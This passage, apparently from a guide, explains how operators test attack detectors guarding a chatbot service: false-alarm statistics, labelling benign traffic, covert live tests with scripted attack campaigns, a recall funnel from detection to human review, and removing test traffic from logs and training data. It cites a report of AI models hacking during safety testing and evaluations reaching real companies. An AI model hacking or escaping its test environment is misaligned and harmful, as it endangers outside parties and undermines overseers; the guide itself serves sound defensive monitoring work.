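A large log can also make a test look more conclusive than it is. Khilar gives the example of a detector that raised no false alarms in 960 windows. Treating the windows as independent suggests a false-alarm rate below 0.3%, but they came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week resemble each other. Counting weeks instead gives an upper bound of about 12%. Similarly, 40,000 prompts from four tools are closer to four observations of how attackers behave than to 40,000.

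The benign examples should come from the service that the detector will protect, preferably from weeks after the training period. They should include customers whose harmless work looks suspicious, like the benchmarking customer that set off Khilar's detectors. An operator that labels authorised tests as benign because the sender had permission will train the detector to ignore attacks. The training label should describe the behaviour, and a separate field should record the permission for the operator to consult when deciding how to respond.

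### Testing the live detector

A detector can pass every offline test and still fail in production because a server drops some of the logs or nobody reads the alerts. The operator can check the whole chain by sending scripted attacks through the live service from accounts that look ordinary. The reviewers don't know about the test, but one or two people hold a list of the accounts and can stop it. If the requests carry signatures, the system must remove them before the traffic reaches the detector, or the detector could get a perfect score by detecting only the signatures.

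The attacks should have harmless goals and no route to outside systems, given how many evaluations reached real companies in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute is adding internet access controls to its cyber tests, along with live monitoring meant to block misbehaving agents, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Suppose the operator runs 40 small campaigns, ten with each of four tools:

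| Stage | Campaigns remaining |
|---|---|
| **Sent** | 40 |
| **Detector flags at least one request** | 30 |
| **Alert enters the review queue** | 24 |
| **A person opens it within a day** | 18 |
| **That person recognises an attack** | 15 |

The detector's recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86% if the campaigns are independent, but the recall of the whole chain is only 37.5%. Of the 15 campaigns lost after detection, 12 were lost because the alert never reached the queue or nobody opened it in time, so the operator would gain more from fixing those stages than from slightly improving the classifier.

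The operator should measure time to detect from the first hostile request to the first alert, and separately record when a person acts. The ten missed campaigns have to count as longer than any measured time. Leaving them out might lower the median from two hours to 50 minutes. Recording how many attacks succeeded before the alert also helps, since a fast script can do more in two minutes than a slow one does in two hours.

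Test traffic can distort any figure that the operator calculates from its logs. If the pool's customers send 1,000 messages a day and the chatbot refuses 2% of them, adding 2,000 tests with a 97% refusal rate makes usage appear to triple and raises the apparent refusal rate to 65%. The operator can keep the list of test accounts where the detector cannot read it, and use the list to exclude their requests from usage statistics, billing and training data. Training a model on the tests would also make later runs of the same suite less informative.

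Even after the operator deletes a test's text, the test can still affect a detector that has learned from it. A clustering monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built keeps suspicious requests to compare with later ones, so a leftover test could make an innocent customer's similar question look like part of a campaign. The operator should also remove the tests from those clusters and from the records of normal traffic, but keep a restricted copy for auditing. It can then replay a day of ordinary traffic and check that the detector gives the same scores as before the test.
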